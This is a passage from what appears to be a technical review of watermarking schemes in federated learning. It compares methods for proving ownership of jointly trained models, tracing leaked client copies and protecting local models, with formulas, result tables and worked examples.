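| 20 | 79.85% | 79.36% | 99.63% | 99.43% |
| 30 | 77.88% | 77.85% | 98.97% | 89.29% |
| 40 | 76.21% | 75.18% | 98.22% | 58.20% |
| 50 | 75.29% | 74.55% | 93.87% | 67.06% |

The server's message was fully readable in every case. Removing either side's watermark made no significant difference to detection of the other, so the two didn't appear to interfere. FedIPR's decline fits the argument that separate client marks weaken in larger groups. But RISE's clients also have separate marks, and theirs declined much less, so the design of the watermark matters as well as the number of keys.

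RISE did less well on some harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2, a compact image network, recognised only 69.90% of the triggers. On Tiny ImageNet, the accuracy of DenseNet-121, a deeper network, fell from 47.51% to 44.04%. The clients are also not fully independent in practice. A client that finds a stolen copy of the lower layers can't test its triggers on them alone, because only the upper layers turn the signals into a class. It needs the server's help unless the thief has put both parts together.

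*Server-Enforced Watermarking in U-Shaped Split Federated Learning*, by largely the same team, covers a different kind of owner, a company that supplies the whole model. Its scheme, Sigil, marks the clients' layers through the gradients that the server returns. The server limits the watermark's gradient to a set fraction of the ordinary one, partly so that clients don't notice it. With ten clients and a 1% limit, at least 99% of the watermark's bits were correct on four networks, and accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of the unmarked models. With 100 clients, a 1% limit gave 89% correct bits and a 10% limit gave 100%, both above the 70% that the researchers require as proof. Sigil gives the clients no watermark of their own, so it suits a company that owns the model outright better than a group of hospitals that built one together.

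## The case for a different watermark in each client's copy

Suppose the five hospitals find their diagnostic model for sale online and use their shared watermark to prove it is theirs. They still don't know which of them leaked it, so the leaker can stay in the project, collect each new version and sell that too. *FedCIP* gives this as the reason proving ownership isn't enough. A tracing watermark is different in each client's copy, so the owner can find out whose copy leaked.

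In *Who Leaked the Model?*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2023) mention a leak outside federated learning, in which users passed on a language model that Meta had distributed only to a restricted group. They expect the risk to be greater in federated learning, where every client receives the model.

In most tracing schemes, the server makes one copy of the global model for each client after averaging, embeds a different watermark in each copy and records who receives which. If a suspicious model turns up, the owner tests it for every client's watermark and looks for the best match.

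### Why separate trigger sets are not enough

The obvious method is to give each client's copy its own trigger set. Yu and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, using two simple kinds of trigger pattern. After four rounds of marking, at least 87% of the clients had a collision, meaning that one copy passed the test for more than one client.

The main cause was a shortage of labels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so with 100 clients, about ten must share each label. A network trained to classify one odd pattern as "automobile" tends to classify another the same way. In one trial, 87.5% of the clients the test picked out had the same target label as the true recipient. Yu and colleagues concluded that both the triggers and their labels must be unique to each client.

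### FedTracker: a shared watermark and a separate fingerprint

FedTracker avoids the shortage of labels by using bit strings instead of triggers to trace copies. In each round, the server first embeds one trigger set in the global model, using the gradient correction described earlier. It then makes a copy for each client and adds a different 128-bit fingerprint to the scale parameters of each copy's normalisation layers. The owner can prove ownership by querying a suspect model with the triggers through an online service, but needs the model's weights to read the fingerprint.

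FedTracker's fingerprints work much like FedIPR's messages, with a secret matrix for each client. Because each copy has to carry only one fingerprint, the fingerprints for 50 clients can total 6,400 bits, far more than the 896 scale parameters in FedIPR's AlexNet could hold.

To find the leaker, Shao and colleagues could simply count the matching bits for each client, but this can produce ties. They use a similarity score instead:

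$$\mathrm{FSS}_i = \sum_{j} \min(\delta,\ b_{ij} f_{ij})$$

Here $b_{ij}$ is the projection for bit $j$ of client $i$, $f_{ij}$ is the intended bit, written as +1 or −1, and $\delta$ caps each bit's contribution to the score. Suppose the cap is 0.1 and a damaged copy matches 127 of 128 bits for two clients. If all the correct bits reach the cap, they contribute 12.7 to each client's score. The wrong bit subtracts 0.01 for the first client and 0.50 for the second, so their scores are 12.69 and 12.20, and the first client is the better match.

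In tests with 10 to 50 clients, this score identified the right client every time, and model accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Counting bits was usually reliable too, but with ResNet-18 and 30 clients it identified the right client for only 23.3% of the copies. That result may be a fluke, since counting bits made no errors for the same network with 50 clients.

### Decodable Unique Watermarking: triggers made from a key

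Yu and colleagues kept the triggers and solved the shortage of labels by giving the network more possible outputs. Their method, Decodable Unique Watermarking, gives each client a key with at least as many digits as there are clients. Client 3's key has a 1 in the third position and 0 everywhere else. An existing image encoder hides each client's key in pictures from an unrelated collection, and the altered pictures are that client's triggers.

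A ten-class model has no way to answer with a 100-digit key. During watermarking, the server therefore removes the network's last layer, which turns internal features into class scores, and attaches a decoder with one output per digit. It trains the rest of the network until the decoder recovers the client's key from the triggers. Then it puts the original last layer back and sends the copy to the client. The training minimises

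$$\frac{1}{|T_k|}\sum_{x \in T_k} \ell\big(D(f(x;\theta_k)),\ s_k\big) + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\lVert \theta_k - \theta_g \rVert^2$$

where $T_k$ is the client's trigger set, $f$ is the network without its last layer, $D$ is the decoder and $s_k$ is the key. The second term keeps the copy's parameters $\theta_k$ close to those of the unmarked global model, $\theta_g$, because the server has no ordinary training data to protect the main task. The decoder itself never changes. Its weights for different clients point in perpendicular directions, so learning one client's key has little effect on the outputs for the others.

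After one round of marking on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, the server could trace every copy with the decoder but only 6% without it, no better than guessing among the ten clients that share a label. After full training, tracing was perfect on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a mixed collection of digits, and accuracy fell by 0.03, 0.63 and 2.34 percentage points respectively. With 600 clients on the digits, the copies recognised only 73% of their own triggers, but the next-best client scored about 10%, so tracing still worked every time.

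Yu and colleagues say the test needs no access to the suspect model's parameters. However, the owner has to replace the model's last layer, which is impossible if the thief offers only an online service. For that case, Yu and colleagues suggest adding a shared trigger set, which didn't interfere with tracing in their experiment. As with FedTracker, the owner could then prove ownership through the service but not identify the client who leaked the model.

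The server also started marking only after 20 or 40 rounds, on the grounds that early models aren't worth protecting. But on the digits, the model was already 85.20% accurate by then, compared with 88.55% at the end, so a client could have kept that unmarked copy and lost little accuracy.

### How averaging mixes the watermarks

Even if the server marks each client's copy separately, averaging the returned copies mixes their watermarks. Suppose the server averages ten copies equally, and each copy's watermark raises a different weight by 0.20. If the clients' training doesn't change these weights, all ten are 0.02 higher in the global model. The server then copies this model and restores the full 0.20 increase to each client's own weight, but the other nine weights in each copy remain 0.02 higher.

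In the next round, each of those traces grows to (0.20 + 9 × 0.02)/10 = 0.038. After seven rounds it is about 0.104, so every copy contains all the other clients' watermarks at more than half strength. If two watermarks push the same weight in opposite directions, they cancel instead. In both cases, the copies become harder to tell apart.

### TraMark: average most of the model, but not the watermarks

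Xu and colleagues presented TraMark at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. It reserves a small part of the model for watermarks and leaves that part out of the average:

1. For the first half of training, the server uses ordinary federated averaging without watermarks.
2. It then selects the 1% of parameters closest to zero as the watermark region. The other 99% form the task region. This division stays fixed.
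3. Each client trains its whole copy on its own data and sends the server its update.
4. The server averages the updates in the task region. In the watermark region, each copy keeps only its own client's update.
5. The server trains each copy on that client's trigger set, changing only the watermark region.
6. It sends the copies out, and the process repeats from step 3.

The fourth step, called masked aggregation, gives client $i$ the model

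$$\tilde{\theta}_i = \theta_i + M_m \odot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \Delta_j + M_w \odot \Delta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the copy the client received, $\Delta_i$ is its update and $n$ is the number of clients. The mask $M_m$ is 1 for parameters in the task region and 0 elsewhere, $M_w$ is the reverse, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

Suppose two clients each have a model with one task weight and one watermark weight. Their copies are (0.50, 0.01) and (0.50, −0.03), and their updates are (0.10, 0.02) and (0.30, −0.01). Both task weights rise by the average task update, 0.20, to 0.70. Each watermark weight changes only by its own client's update, giving 0.03 and −0.04. The clients therefore share what they learned about the task while keeping separate watermarks.

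The server waits before choosing the region because the initial weights are random and their size doesn't indicate their importance. Once the network is partly trained, small weights usually matter less to the task.

Xu and colleagues used 100 handwritten digits per client as triggers. One client's triggers were all zeros, another's all ones and so on, and each digit had its own target class. To test a suspect model, the owner runs all the digits through it and sees which client's set it classifies most accurately. The owner can do this through an online service, even to trace the model to a client.

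### TraMark's results

Xu and colleagues compared TraMark with FedTracker on four image datasets and ten clients. The results for unevenly distributed data were:

| Dataset | Accuracy without watermark | FedTracker accuracy | FedTracker copies traced | TraMark accuracy | TraMark copies traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.52% | 67.50% | 100% | 91.31% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.01% | 83.42% | 50% | 86.26% | 100% |
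| CIFAR-100 | 60.19% | 60.12% | 90% | 58.95% | 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 20.09% | 20.00% | 100% | 20.06% | 100% |
| Average, including even data | 65.44% | 61.25% | 87.50% | 64.90% | 99.58% |

TraMark reduced accuracy by an average of 0.54 percentage points. One accuracy figure listed for evenly distributed data would raise the loss to 0.64 points, but it doesn't fit the paper's other averages and is probably a misprint. FedTracker's average loss of 4.19 points comes mostly from Fashion-MNIST with unevenly distributed data. Without that case, it would be 1.36 points.

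FedTracker's tracing rates are harder to explain, since Shao and colleagues traced every copy in their own tests, including on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues attribute the rates to collisions after averaging. The two teams used different settings, so this comparison alone doesn't show that fingerprints generally fail.

The network tested on Tiny ImageNet classified only a fifth of its images correctly, so there would be little reason to steal it. A more convincing test used a pretrained vision transformer, 100 clients and ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes. The clients' copies averaged 77.80% accuracy, and the server could trace all of them.

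TraMark is sensitive to its settings. Halving the watermark region to 0.5% of the parameters reduced the tracing rate to 84.17%, and using 50 triggers instead of 100 reduced it to 54.17%. With uneven data, skipping the unmarked first phase lowered average accuracy by 4.65 points.

However, that phase leaves a serious gap in protection. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, clients received unmarked models for 50 of the 100 rounds, and Sakhnovych found that a model can be worth stealing well before training ends. A server could use a shared watermark during this phase, which would prove ownership but not identify a leaker.

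### False matches and the number of classes

Picking the client whose watermark best matches the suspect model is risky if that model did not come from the project, because one client will usually score highest anyway. Xu and colleagues estimate that an unmarked model will match a particular client with probability $1/r$, where $r$ is the number of classes, or one in ten for a ten-class model. The owner should first establish that the model came from the project, as FedTracker does with its shared triggers, and require the best match to be clearly better than the rest.

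TraMark also needs at least one class per client. Xu and colleagues suggest adding unused outputs to the model before training. On CIFAR-10, they expanded the classifier from 10 to 20 outputs, and tracing remained perfect with a loss of 0.34 points. But a ten-class model with 20 outputs looks suspicious, and a thief could delete the extra outputs along with any watermark answers that depend on them.

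### What tracing costs the server

TraMark took 0.67 seconds to mark one copy of a CIFAR-10 model, compared with 0.35 seconds for FedTracker. For ten clients, TraMark added 6.85 seconds per round, which is little for a group of hospitals. With 1,000 phones per round, the same server would need about 11 minutes to mark the copies one after another. Marking, averaging and fully testing every copy took 74.35 seconds with TraMark and 13.32 seconds with FedTracker, but the owner needs the full test only when it suspects a leak.

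Giving each client a differently watermarked copy doesn't increase network traffic if the server already sends the model to each client individually, but the server can no longer broadcast one file to everyone.

TraMark's larger drawback is reduced privacy. The server needs each client's own update for the watermark region, so it can't use secure aggregation for the whole model. In principle, the clients could apply secure aggregation to the task region only, but they would have to know where that region ends, which would show them where the watermarks are. FedTracker, like WAFFLE, needs only the average and can work with secure aggregation.

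### Language models: one watermark in different places

Training a separate watermark for each client takes a lot of computation with large language models. *EmbTracker* describes a way to train the watermark only once. The server trains the embedding of one trigger word to produce a chosen response, then saves that embedding. For each client, it picks a different trigger word and replaces that word's embedding with the saved one. The client's copy then gives the chosen response to its own trigger word without further training.

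The server changes only 4,096 of the roughly 7 billion parameters in the language model Llama-2-7B this way. Clients keep the embeddings frozen while they train their add-on modules, so they don't weaken the watermark or send it back for averaging. After each round, the server gives the modules some extra watermark training, which is the same for every client.

The experiments covered 11 datasets, including text classification, question answering and questions about pictures. With ten clients, the models gave the chosen response to between 95.20% and 100% of the inputs containing their own trigger. Accuracy mostly fell by no more than one or two points, though on one picture task it fell from 49.74% to 46.30%. TraMark's response rates were lower in all 14 settings where a comparison was possible, and below 90% in four of them.

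*EmbTracker*'s comparison with FedTracker is less fair. It treats a fingerprint similarity below 90% as a failure to trace, but Shao and colleagues accuse the client with the highest similarity, however low it is. A similarity of 87% can therefore identify the right client.

Each client signs a message with its private key, and a hash of the signature selects that client's word from the model's vocabulary. With Llama-2's 32,000 vocabulary entries, the chance that at least two clients get the same word is about 0.1% for ten clients but 14% for 100, so the server would need to check for duplicates. It would also need to check for very common words.

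If the original language model is public, a client can also compare the embeddings in its copy with the public ones. Only the trigger word's embedding would differ, so the client could find it and restore the original.

### Image generators: tracing from the pictures

*FedOT* deals with a similar weakness in latent diffusion models. These models generate an image in compressed form, called a latent, which a separate decoder turns into a full image. In federated training, the clients usually update only the part that generates the latent, so the server can put a watermark in the decoder once, before training starts. Every image then contains 48 hidden bits. The first 16 are the same for all clients and show that the image came from the project, while the other 32 identify the client's copy.

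A thief can remove this watermark by replacing the decoder with the public original. To discourage this, the server first changes how the model represents images, so that the public decoder no longer produces normal pictures. *FedOT* compares several such changes on Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, with five clients. The figures below are FID scores, which measure how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

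| Model | With its own decoder | After the thief swaps the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion, no federated training | 22.99 | – |
| Watermark only | 16.69 | 17.05 |
| Watermark and negative images | 20.37 | 40.54 |
| Watermark and mirrored latents | 21.48 | 70.62 |
| Watermark and shifted latents | 22.43 | 92.50 |

The swap always removed the watermark, but without the extra protection it hardly affected the pictures. The researchers consider the negative version the best compromise. It traced 93.2% of test images to the right client, compared with 99.3% for the watermark alone. With 5, 10 and 20 clients, overall detection rates were 95.3%, 94.7% and 94.1%.

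The protection lowers picture quality. Federated training improved the FID score by 6.3 points with a watermark alone, but by only 2.6 points with the negative version. The pictures also matched their text descriptions slightly less well than those from the original Stable Diffusion. A thief might get around the protection, too. With the public decoder, the negative version produces pictures with inverted brightness, and inverting them again might make them usable.

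One picture is also weak evidence. A picture passes the test if at least 69% of the shared bits match, which means at least 12 of 16. If the bits in unrelated pictures are random, about 3.8% of those pictures would pass. The owner should therefore test many pictures from the same source before accusing anyone.

### FedCIP: narrowing the suspects over several leaks

All these schemes require the server to alter the model. In *FedCIP*, the clients embed the watermarks instead, which also works when the server can't read the model. Everyone in a round receives the same global model, but the watermark changes over time.

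The server divides training into cycles of one or more rounds and selects a new group of clients for each cycle. It assigns every client its own section of the model's parameters, so their watermarks don't overlap. In each new cycle, the participating clients replace the old watermark bits in their sections with new ones. The server can therefore tell which cycle a leaked model came from and check its records to see which clients took part. If the same client leaks models from several cycles, it must appear in the records for all of those cycles.

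With $K$ clients, a fraction $c$ taking part in each cycle and $n$ leaks, *FedCIP* estimates that the lists will have $Kc^n$ clients in common. It considers the leaker identified once

$$c^n K \le 1$$

For ten clients with half taking part, four leaks are enough to meet the condition, because 10 × 0.5⁴ = 0.625. For 100 clients with a tenth taking part, two are enough, because 100 × 0.1² = 1.

This formula is too optimistic because it treats the leaker like any other client. The leaker is always on the list, so the number that matters is how many innocent clients remain with it. In the second example, each cycle has nine innocent participants out of 99, or one in 11. If the server selects clients at random, the expected number of innocent suspects is $99 \times (1/11)^n$:

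| Leaks from different cycles | Innocent clients still under suspicion, on average | Chance that only the leaker remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 41% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 93% |

After two leaks, at least one innocent client would therefore still be a suspect more often than not. Three leaks would usually be enough to identify the leaker, if the same client leaked all three models. If two clients each leaked one model, the lists of suspects might have no one in common, or only an innocent client.

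The records also need to list who received each model, not just who helped train it. In ordinary federated averaging, clients joining a new cycle start from a global model that still contains the previous cycle's watermark. If one of them leaked that model straight away, the watermark would identify the wrong group.

A careful thief can avoid detection by leaking only once. If every client receives the same finished model, a leaked copy doesn't show which client was responsible. *FedCIP* therefore works best against a thief who keeps selling new versions. With a different watermark in each client's copy, the owner can identify the client after a single leak.

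### Could the server frame a client?

Separate copies let the server's operator frame a client, because the server has every client's copy too. The operator could leak hospital 4's copy and then accuse the hospital. The watermark would be genuine, and the hospital would have no technical way to show that it wasn't responsible. A dishonest employee or an intruder on the server could do the same without the operator's knowledge.

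The main schemes rule out this possibility by assumption. Shao and colleagues assume an honest server, which also generates all the fingerprints and keys. Xu and colleagues assume that the server is "always reliable", and *EmbTracker* and *FedOT* also rely on a trusted server.

The risk that the server's operator will frame a client for a leak depends on who the operator is. A company that owns the model has little reason to leak its own product to blame a customer. But in a consortium where one hospital runs the server for the others, that hospital could leak a rival's copy for profit so that the rival gets the blame.

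A client's signature can't show whether the client or the server leaked a copy. In *EmbTracker*, the trigger comes from the client's own signature, and an outside authority keeps a record of it. The server can't invent a signature for a client, but it receives the real one to mark the client's copy and can still leak that copy. The authority's record shows which client the watermark belongs to, but not who had access to the marked model.

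*FedCIP* offers more protection if the server handles only encrypted models, because the operator then has no readable copy to leak. The clients still have to trust the operator's records of who took part. For the other schemes, trusted hardware could in principle mark each copy and encrypt it for its recipient, so that the operator never sees the marked copy, but the clients would then have to trust the hardware instead.

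Even if the server is honest, a watermark can identify which copy leaked but not who was responsible. Someone may have stolen the model from hospital 4's computers, or several clients may have combined their copies to disguise the source. A match justifies investigating hospital 4, but the consortium would need other evidence, such as access logs, before expelling it.

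## Whether a watermark protects a local model stolen before aggregation

Most watermarking schemes for federated learning target a client that leaks the global model, but the server's operator can also steal a client's local model. When a hospital trains the global model on its own patients' data and sends the result to the server, the operator can keep a copy before averaging it with the other clients' models. An eavesdropper who breaks the encryption, or a peer in a serverless network, could also copy the local model.

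A server already has the global model, but a local model can be more useful to someone with similar patients. In *RobWE*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2024) compared models adapted to each client with a single shared model on CIFAR-10. When each client had pictures from two of the ten classes, the adapted models reached 87.48% accuracy and the shared model reached 17.31%. With six classes per client, the shared model was more accurate, at 69.73% against 64.31% for the adapted models.

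Hospital 4 would want to show that the stolen copy came from the project and that it is the hospital's own local model. The schemes differ in how well they support each claim.

| Scheme | What a stolen local model should carry | Who can use it as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| WAFFLE | The owner's triggers | The owner |
| FedTracker, TraMark | The tracing watermark of the client that trained it | The server |
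| FedIPR | The client's own watermark, plus weaker ones from other clients | Each client |
| *PPFL-RDSN* | The group's watermark, after the early rounds | Any client, with the shared key |
| Threshold watermarking | The group's watermark, after the early rounds | Any $t$ clients together |
| RobWE | In the uploaded layers, a piece of the server's watermark | The server |

### Local models inherit the owner's watermark

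In WAFFLE, every client starts from a global model that already gives the owner's chosen answers to the trigger inputs. A short period of local training should preserve most of those answers, but the evidence for this is indirect. Sakhnovych found that the watermark in the average of the local models needed little repair late in training. That could be true even if one client's model had lost the watermark. The trigger scores Tekgul and colleagues reported are for global models.

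If an outsider intercepts hospital 4's upload and sells it, the owner can probably show where it came from. But the watermark doesn't help the hospital if the server's operator is the thief, because it supports the operator's own claim to the model.

The same problem arises when one client owns the model. In *Watermarking in Secure Federated Learning*, Yang and colleagues imagine a company, Alice, that trains a model with her customers, the Bobs, and hires Carol to run the server. Alice embeds the watermark, and a trusted third party, Trent, verifies it. Each Bob's local model inherits Alice's watermark, so if one leaks, the watermark is evidence that Alice owns it, even though the model also learned from that Bob's data. The Bobs rely on homomorphic encryption for protection against Carol.

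Tracing watermarks could make matters worse for the victim. Hospital 4 trains the copy that carries its own fingerprint, so its upload probably carries that fingerprint too. If an eavesdropper sells the upload, the owner will trace it to hospital 4 and may accuse the hospital of leaking it.

### A client's own watermark is strongest before averaging

FedIPR's clients embed their watermarks during local training, so a local model stolen before aggregation contains a watermark that averaging has not weakened. In the earlier example with ten clients, the bit was correct in the local model but wrong in the global model.

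Li and colleagues came close to measuring this in their free-rider experiment. They report that the server checked each client's local model and read nearly all of the honest clients' bits within 30 rounds, but in the same passage they say that it detected these watermarks in the global model. The results fit either account, because a free rider's message would be missing from both kinds of model. If the server did test local models, the evidence is strong, because an unrelated model would match all of a 20-bit message about once in a million tries and all of a 60-bit message less than once in $10^{18}$.

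The phrase "within 30 rounds" also leaves some doubt about whether the watermark protects local models stolen earlier. A client may need several rounds to embed its full message, so a model stolen in round 2 could contain only part of it.

Noise added for privacy also complicates verification. Li and colleagues added random noise to the local models before clients sent them, and verified the watermarks after averaging. Averaging ten equally weighted models reduces independent noise to about 32% of its original size ($1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$), but a thief who copies one upload gets all of its noise. The client's watermark is also stronger in the upload than in the average, so only a test on the uploads could show whether the added noise or the stronger watermark matters more.

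Clients can also watermark their data. In *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025), clients watermark their training text before helping to fine-tune a language model. This text leaves a trace, called "radioactivity", in a model trained on it. The trace should be strongest in the client's own local model, but each client tests for it in the global model.

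### Telling a local model from a global one

Finding hospital 4's message in a suspect model doesn't prove that someone copied the hospital's upload. Each FedIPR client embeds its own message in every round so that the message eventually appears in the global model too, and any client could have leaked that model.

Dilution could help show when a model was stolen. Suppose hospital 4 adds a second message for one round only. The message would be readable in that round's local model, but averaging would remove most of it from the global model. Finding the complete message in a suspect copy would therefore be good evidence that someone took the copy before aggregation. This is an inference from how averaging works and needs testing. The hospital would also have to keep a dated record of each round's message.

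*FedCIP* already produces something similar, because its clients replace their watermarks at the start of each cycle. Suppose five of ten clients take part in a new cycle, and each embeds ten new bits in its own section of the model. In the first round, hospital 4's local model contains its own ten new bits but not those of the other four participants. A test for the whole 50-bit watermark would find those ten and, on average, half of the other 40, or 30 bits in all, so the watermark would look badly damaged. Checking each section separately would show one complete message and four that match only by chance, which points to hospital 4's upload. In later rounds of the cycle, the other clients' bits arrive through the global model and the pattern disappears.

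*FedCIP* doesn't include such a test, and ten bits are weak evidence on their own. The scheme relies on encryption or other secure aggregation to protect local models from the server.

### Personalised models: RobWE

In personalised federated learning, clients train part of the model together, but each ends up with its own version. RobWE divides an image classifier into shared layers, which extract features from an image, and a private head, which uses those features to predict a class. In each round, a client makes ten training passes on the head and one on the shared layers, then uploads only the shared layers.

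The client hides its own message in the head, using much the same method as Uchida and colleagues. Since the head is never averaged, other clients can't dilute the message or interfere with it. For the shared layers, the server cuts a common watermark into slices and gives each client one slice, with a separate location and a matrix for embedding it.

In a test with ten clients and messages of 50 to 150 bits, Xu, Tan and colleagues read at least 98% of each client's private bits from its personalised model. With FedIPR, detection ranged from 49% to 78%. The test put FedIPR at a disadvantage, because the clients' messages totalled 500 to 1,500 bits and the network had only 128 channels to hold them. FedIPR's capacity theorem guarantees average detection of only 63% for 500 bits in that many channels, and 54% for 1,500. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of keeping the watermark out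 of the average, but not how FedIPR performs within its capacity.

The private message protects against an intruder who steals the complete model from the hospital's computers. It doesn't protect the upload, because the message is in the head, which stays with the hospital. A server that copies the upload gets the shared layers and the slice, and it already knows the slice's bits, location and matrix. It could remove the slice or present it as its own watermark. The server would still have to train a new head before it could classify anything, which might be easy with some suitable data.

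RobWE provides clear measurements on uploads before averaging. The server reads the watermark slice in each upload to catch clients who deliberately embed the wrong bits. The slice is weaker if a client has taken part only a few times, so the server compares each client with others that have embedded theirs equally often. In experiments with 100 clients, 20% or 40% tampered with their slices. Across eight settings, the average detection rate for the slices ranged from 94.61% to 97.45% for honest clients and from 79.11% to 87.33% for tamperers. The server caught at least 90% of tamperers and wrongly flagged at most 5% of honest clients.

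These figures show that a watermark can be read from a local model before aggregation. But the check requires the server to read every upload, so a dishonest server operator could steal the models. Xu, Tan and colleagues leave protection against an untrusted server to future work.

### Signals too weak to see in one update

In *PPFL-RDSN*, all clients use a shared secret key to choose between 0.01% and 1% of the model's weights, which they push together. Each push is smaller than the ordinary variation in training, so an outsider who inspects one client's update can't tell which weights carry the watermark. Averaging reduces the random variation but preserves the shared push.

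Someone with the key can do better by adding up the evidence from all the chosen weights. Suppose there are $|J|$ of them, each client moves them by $\alpha$, and the random variation in each weight has standard deviation $\sigma$. If the variation is independent, averaging the updates of $K$ clients gives a signal-to-noise ratio of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sigma}\sqrt{K\,|J|}$$

With 500 chosen weights and a push one tenth as large as the noise, one client's update has a ratio of 2.2. Chance would produce a result that high about once in 80 tests. The average of ten updates has a ratio of 7.1, which chance would produce less than once in a trillion tests, so here the signal becomes convincing only after aggregation. With 10,000 chosen weights, however, a single update already has a ratio of 10, so the weak watermark is hidden only from people without the key.

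A thief who copies a whole local model also gets more than one round's update. After the early rounds, the global model contains the accumulated updates from all clients, and each client starts its next local model from that global model. Hospital 4's upload should therefore carry the group's watermark even if the hospital's latest contribution is too faint to detect.

Any client can use this watermark against the server if the server doesn't have the key. *PPFL-RDSN* isn't entirely clear about whether it does. Clients verify the global model to make sure the server hasn't replaced it, but one passage describes verification as a server-side procedure. Even if only the clients have the key, a shared watermark identifies the group, not the hospital whose upload the thief copied.

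The experiments measure the quality of reconstructed images and give no detection rates for global or local models. They also can't separate the watermark's effect on quality from that of the privacy noise, because the results for models with noise and a watermark are identical to those listed for models with noise in an earlier comparison.

### What one share leaves in a local model

Threshold watermarking hides the key by dividing it among the clients, so one might expect a single client's upload to contain no usable watermark. Bakr and colleagues report scores only for global models, so the following analysis is an inference from their protocol.

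Most of the watermark in an upload should come from earlier rounds, because the client starts training from a global model that has already moved along the key. A first-round upload inherits no watermark and contains only the client's local training and its embedding share.

The effect of the new share depends on how the clients created the key. In the version without a dealer, each client draws its own embedding share $w_k$ at random, and the key $\tau$ is the sum of all $K$ shares. In a large model, the part of one share that points along the key is about

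$$\frac{\langle w_k, \tau \rangle}{\lVert \tau \rVert^2} \approx \frac{1}{K}$$

The client multiplies its share by $s$, so its upload moves along the key by about $s/K$, which is as far as the global model moves in that round. The rest of the share points in unrelated directions and acts as noise. With 32 clients, the whole share is nearly six times as long as the push that remains after averaging. If the share is small compared with the model's weights, the upload should score about as high as the global model.

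With a dealer, a single share can point in any direction. In the earlier five-hospital example, the key was (1, −2) and hospital 3's embedding share was (−20, 10). Multiplying their matching entries and adding the products gives −40, so this share pushes the hospital's upload away from the key. The results for all five hospitals are 0, 30, −40, 15 and 0, which add up to 5, the same result as multiplying the key by itself in this way. With standard secret sharing, a share's entries can also be so large that adding them to the upload would make it useless as a model until the other shares cancel them out.

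A thief who gets into hospital 4's computer could copy the local model before the hospital adds its share. The copy would work normally and still contain the watermark from earlier rounds. With a threshold of three, hospital 4 would need two other hospitals' help to test it. The result would be evidence against a thieving server, which has no key, but it wouldn't show which hospital's model the server took.

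### Training without a server

In a serverless network such as BrainTorrent, which Lansari and colleagues describe, hospitals receive each other's local models directly. WAFFLE would need someone to repair the watermark after each averaging step, but the hospital doing the averaging changes from round to round. If the hospitals took turns repairing it, each would need the secret triggers, and any of them could then claim the watermark or try to erase it.

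A client's own watermark fits this arrangement better. Hospital 4 can mark its model before sending it and test suspicious copies later. It could also send each peer a copy with a different tracing watermark, to find out which peer leaked it. This would apply the server's tracing method to local models, but the hospital would have to prepare several copies each round.

Sharing only averaged models does little to protect local models in a small group. Suppose one weight in hospital 2's model is 0.50, and hospital 2 receives the average of its model and hospital 4's, in which the same weight is 0.60. Hospital 2 can calculate hospital 4's value as 2 × 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.70. Repeating this for every weight recovers hospital 4's entire model, including any watermark.

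Chao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain and distributed digital watermarking effort on federated learning*, argue that existing schemes neglect decentralised training. Their framework combines watermarks with a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. This could help hospital 4 show when it registered its watermark, but a peer could still copy the model.

### When to hide the local model and when to mark it

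If the server needs only the sum of the clients' models, secure aggregation protects against theft by the server better than a watermark does. The server never receives a readable local model to steal, so a client doesn't have to discover the theft or win a dispute afterwards.

Watermarks are more useful when someone has to read individual models. RobWE, TraMark and some robust aggregation rules require the server to read them, and peers in a serverless network may need to read each other's. In these cases, hospital 4 needs a watermark whose key the recipient doesn't have, because an owner's watermark or one issued by the server gives the hospital no independent evidence.

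A client can combine secure aggregation, which hides its upload from the server, with a watermark, which helps it prove ownership if the model is stolen from its own computer. If the client also wants to prove that it contributed to the global model, the watermark has to survive averaging.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could test this protection directly by saving every local model just before aggregation, along with the global model from before and after the round, and running each party's watermark test on every saved model. The experiment should cover the first few rounds and later ones, with both even and uneven data.

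For FedIPR, the experiment would show whether hospital 4's message is readable in its own upload, how clearly it appears in the other hospitals' uploads, and when it first reaches the global model. For WAFFLE, it would show whether any client's training erases the owner's triggers before the server repairs them. For threshold watermarking, it should test each local model with and without its embedding share. The experiment would also need unmarked models to measure false matches, and uploads with different amounts of privacy noise.

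To support hospital 4's full claim, a test should identify its upload, reject unrelated models, and clearly distinguish the upload from the global model and other hospitals' uploads. The one-round message described above would be a good candidate. The experiment should add little work to a normal simulation, since one computer usually trains all the local models. Li and colleagues have published their code, so FedIPR would be a practical place to start.

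## Whether a client's watermark survives aggregation

A client that wants to prove it contributed to the global model needs its own watermark to reach that model and stay in it. Averaging dilutes the watermark, and other clients' messages can collide with it once they exceed the capacity in FedIPR's theorem. *FLClear* points out that triggers can also collide if two clients choose similar patterns but assign them different labels. *FedGMark* (2024), a scheme for models that learn from graphs, also considers malicious clients that interfere by giving the watermarked data a different label from the intended one.

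Ordinary features of federated training cause further problems. The server may not select a client for many rounds, clients may hold very different data, and they may add noise for privacy. The server may also discard unusual updates to protect the model from sabotage, and a watermark can make a client's update look unusual.

### Missed rounds, privacy noise and uneven data

Li and colleagues tested FedIPR under these conditions with ten clients. For the first two, they list the lowest detection rates they found when each client embedded 80 triggers or an 80-bit message:

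| Condition | CIFAR-10, bits read | CIFAR-10, triggers recognised | CIFAR-100, bits read | CIFAR-100, triggers recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to local models | 96.25% | 97.50% | 91.25% | 93.75% |
| Server selects only some clients | 97.50% | 68.75% | 96.25% | 62.50% |

Missed rounds reduce trigger detection the most. Li and colleagues report that detection stayed constant as long as the server selected more than a fifth of the clients, so the low trigger rates probably come from selecting a smaller share. Even these low rates are strong evidence, since random guesses among ten classes would almost never match 55 of 80 triggers.

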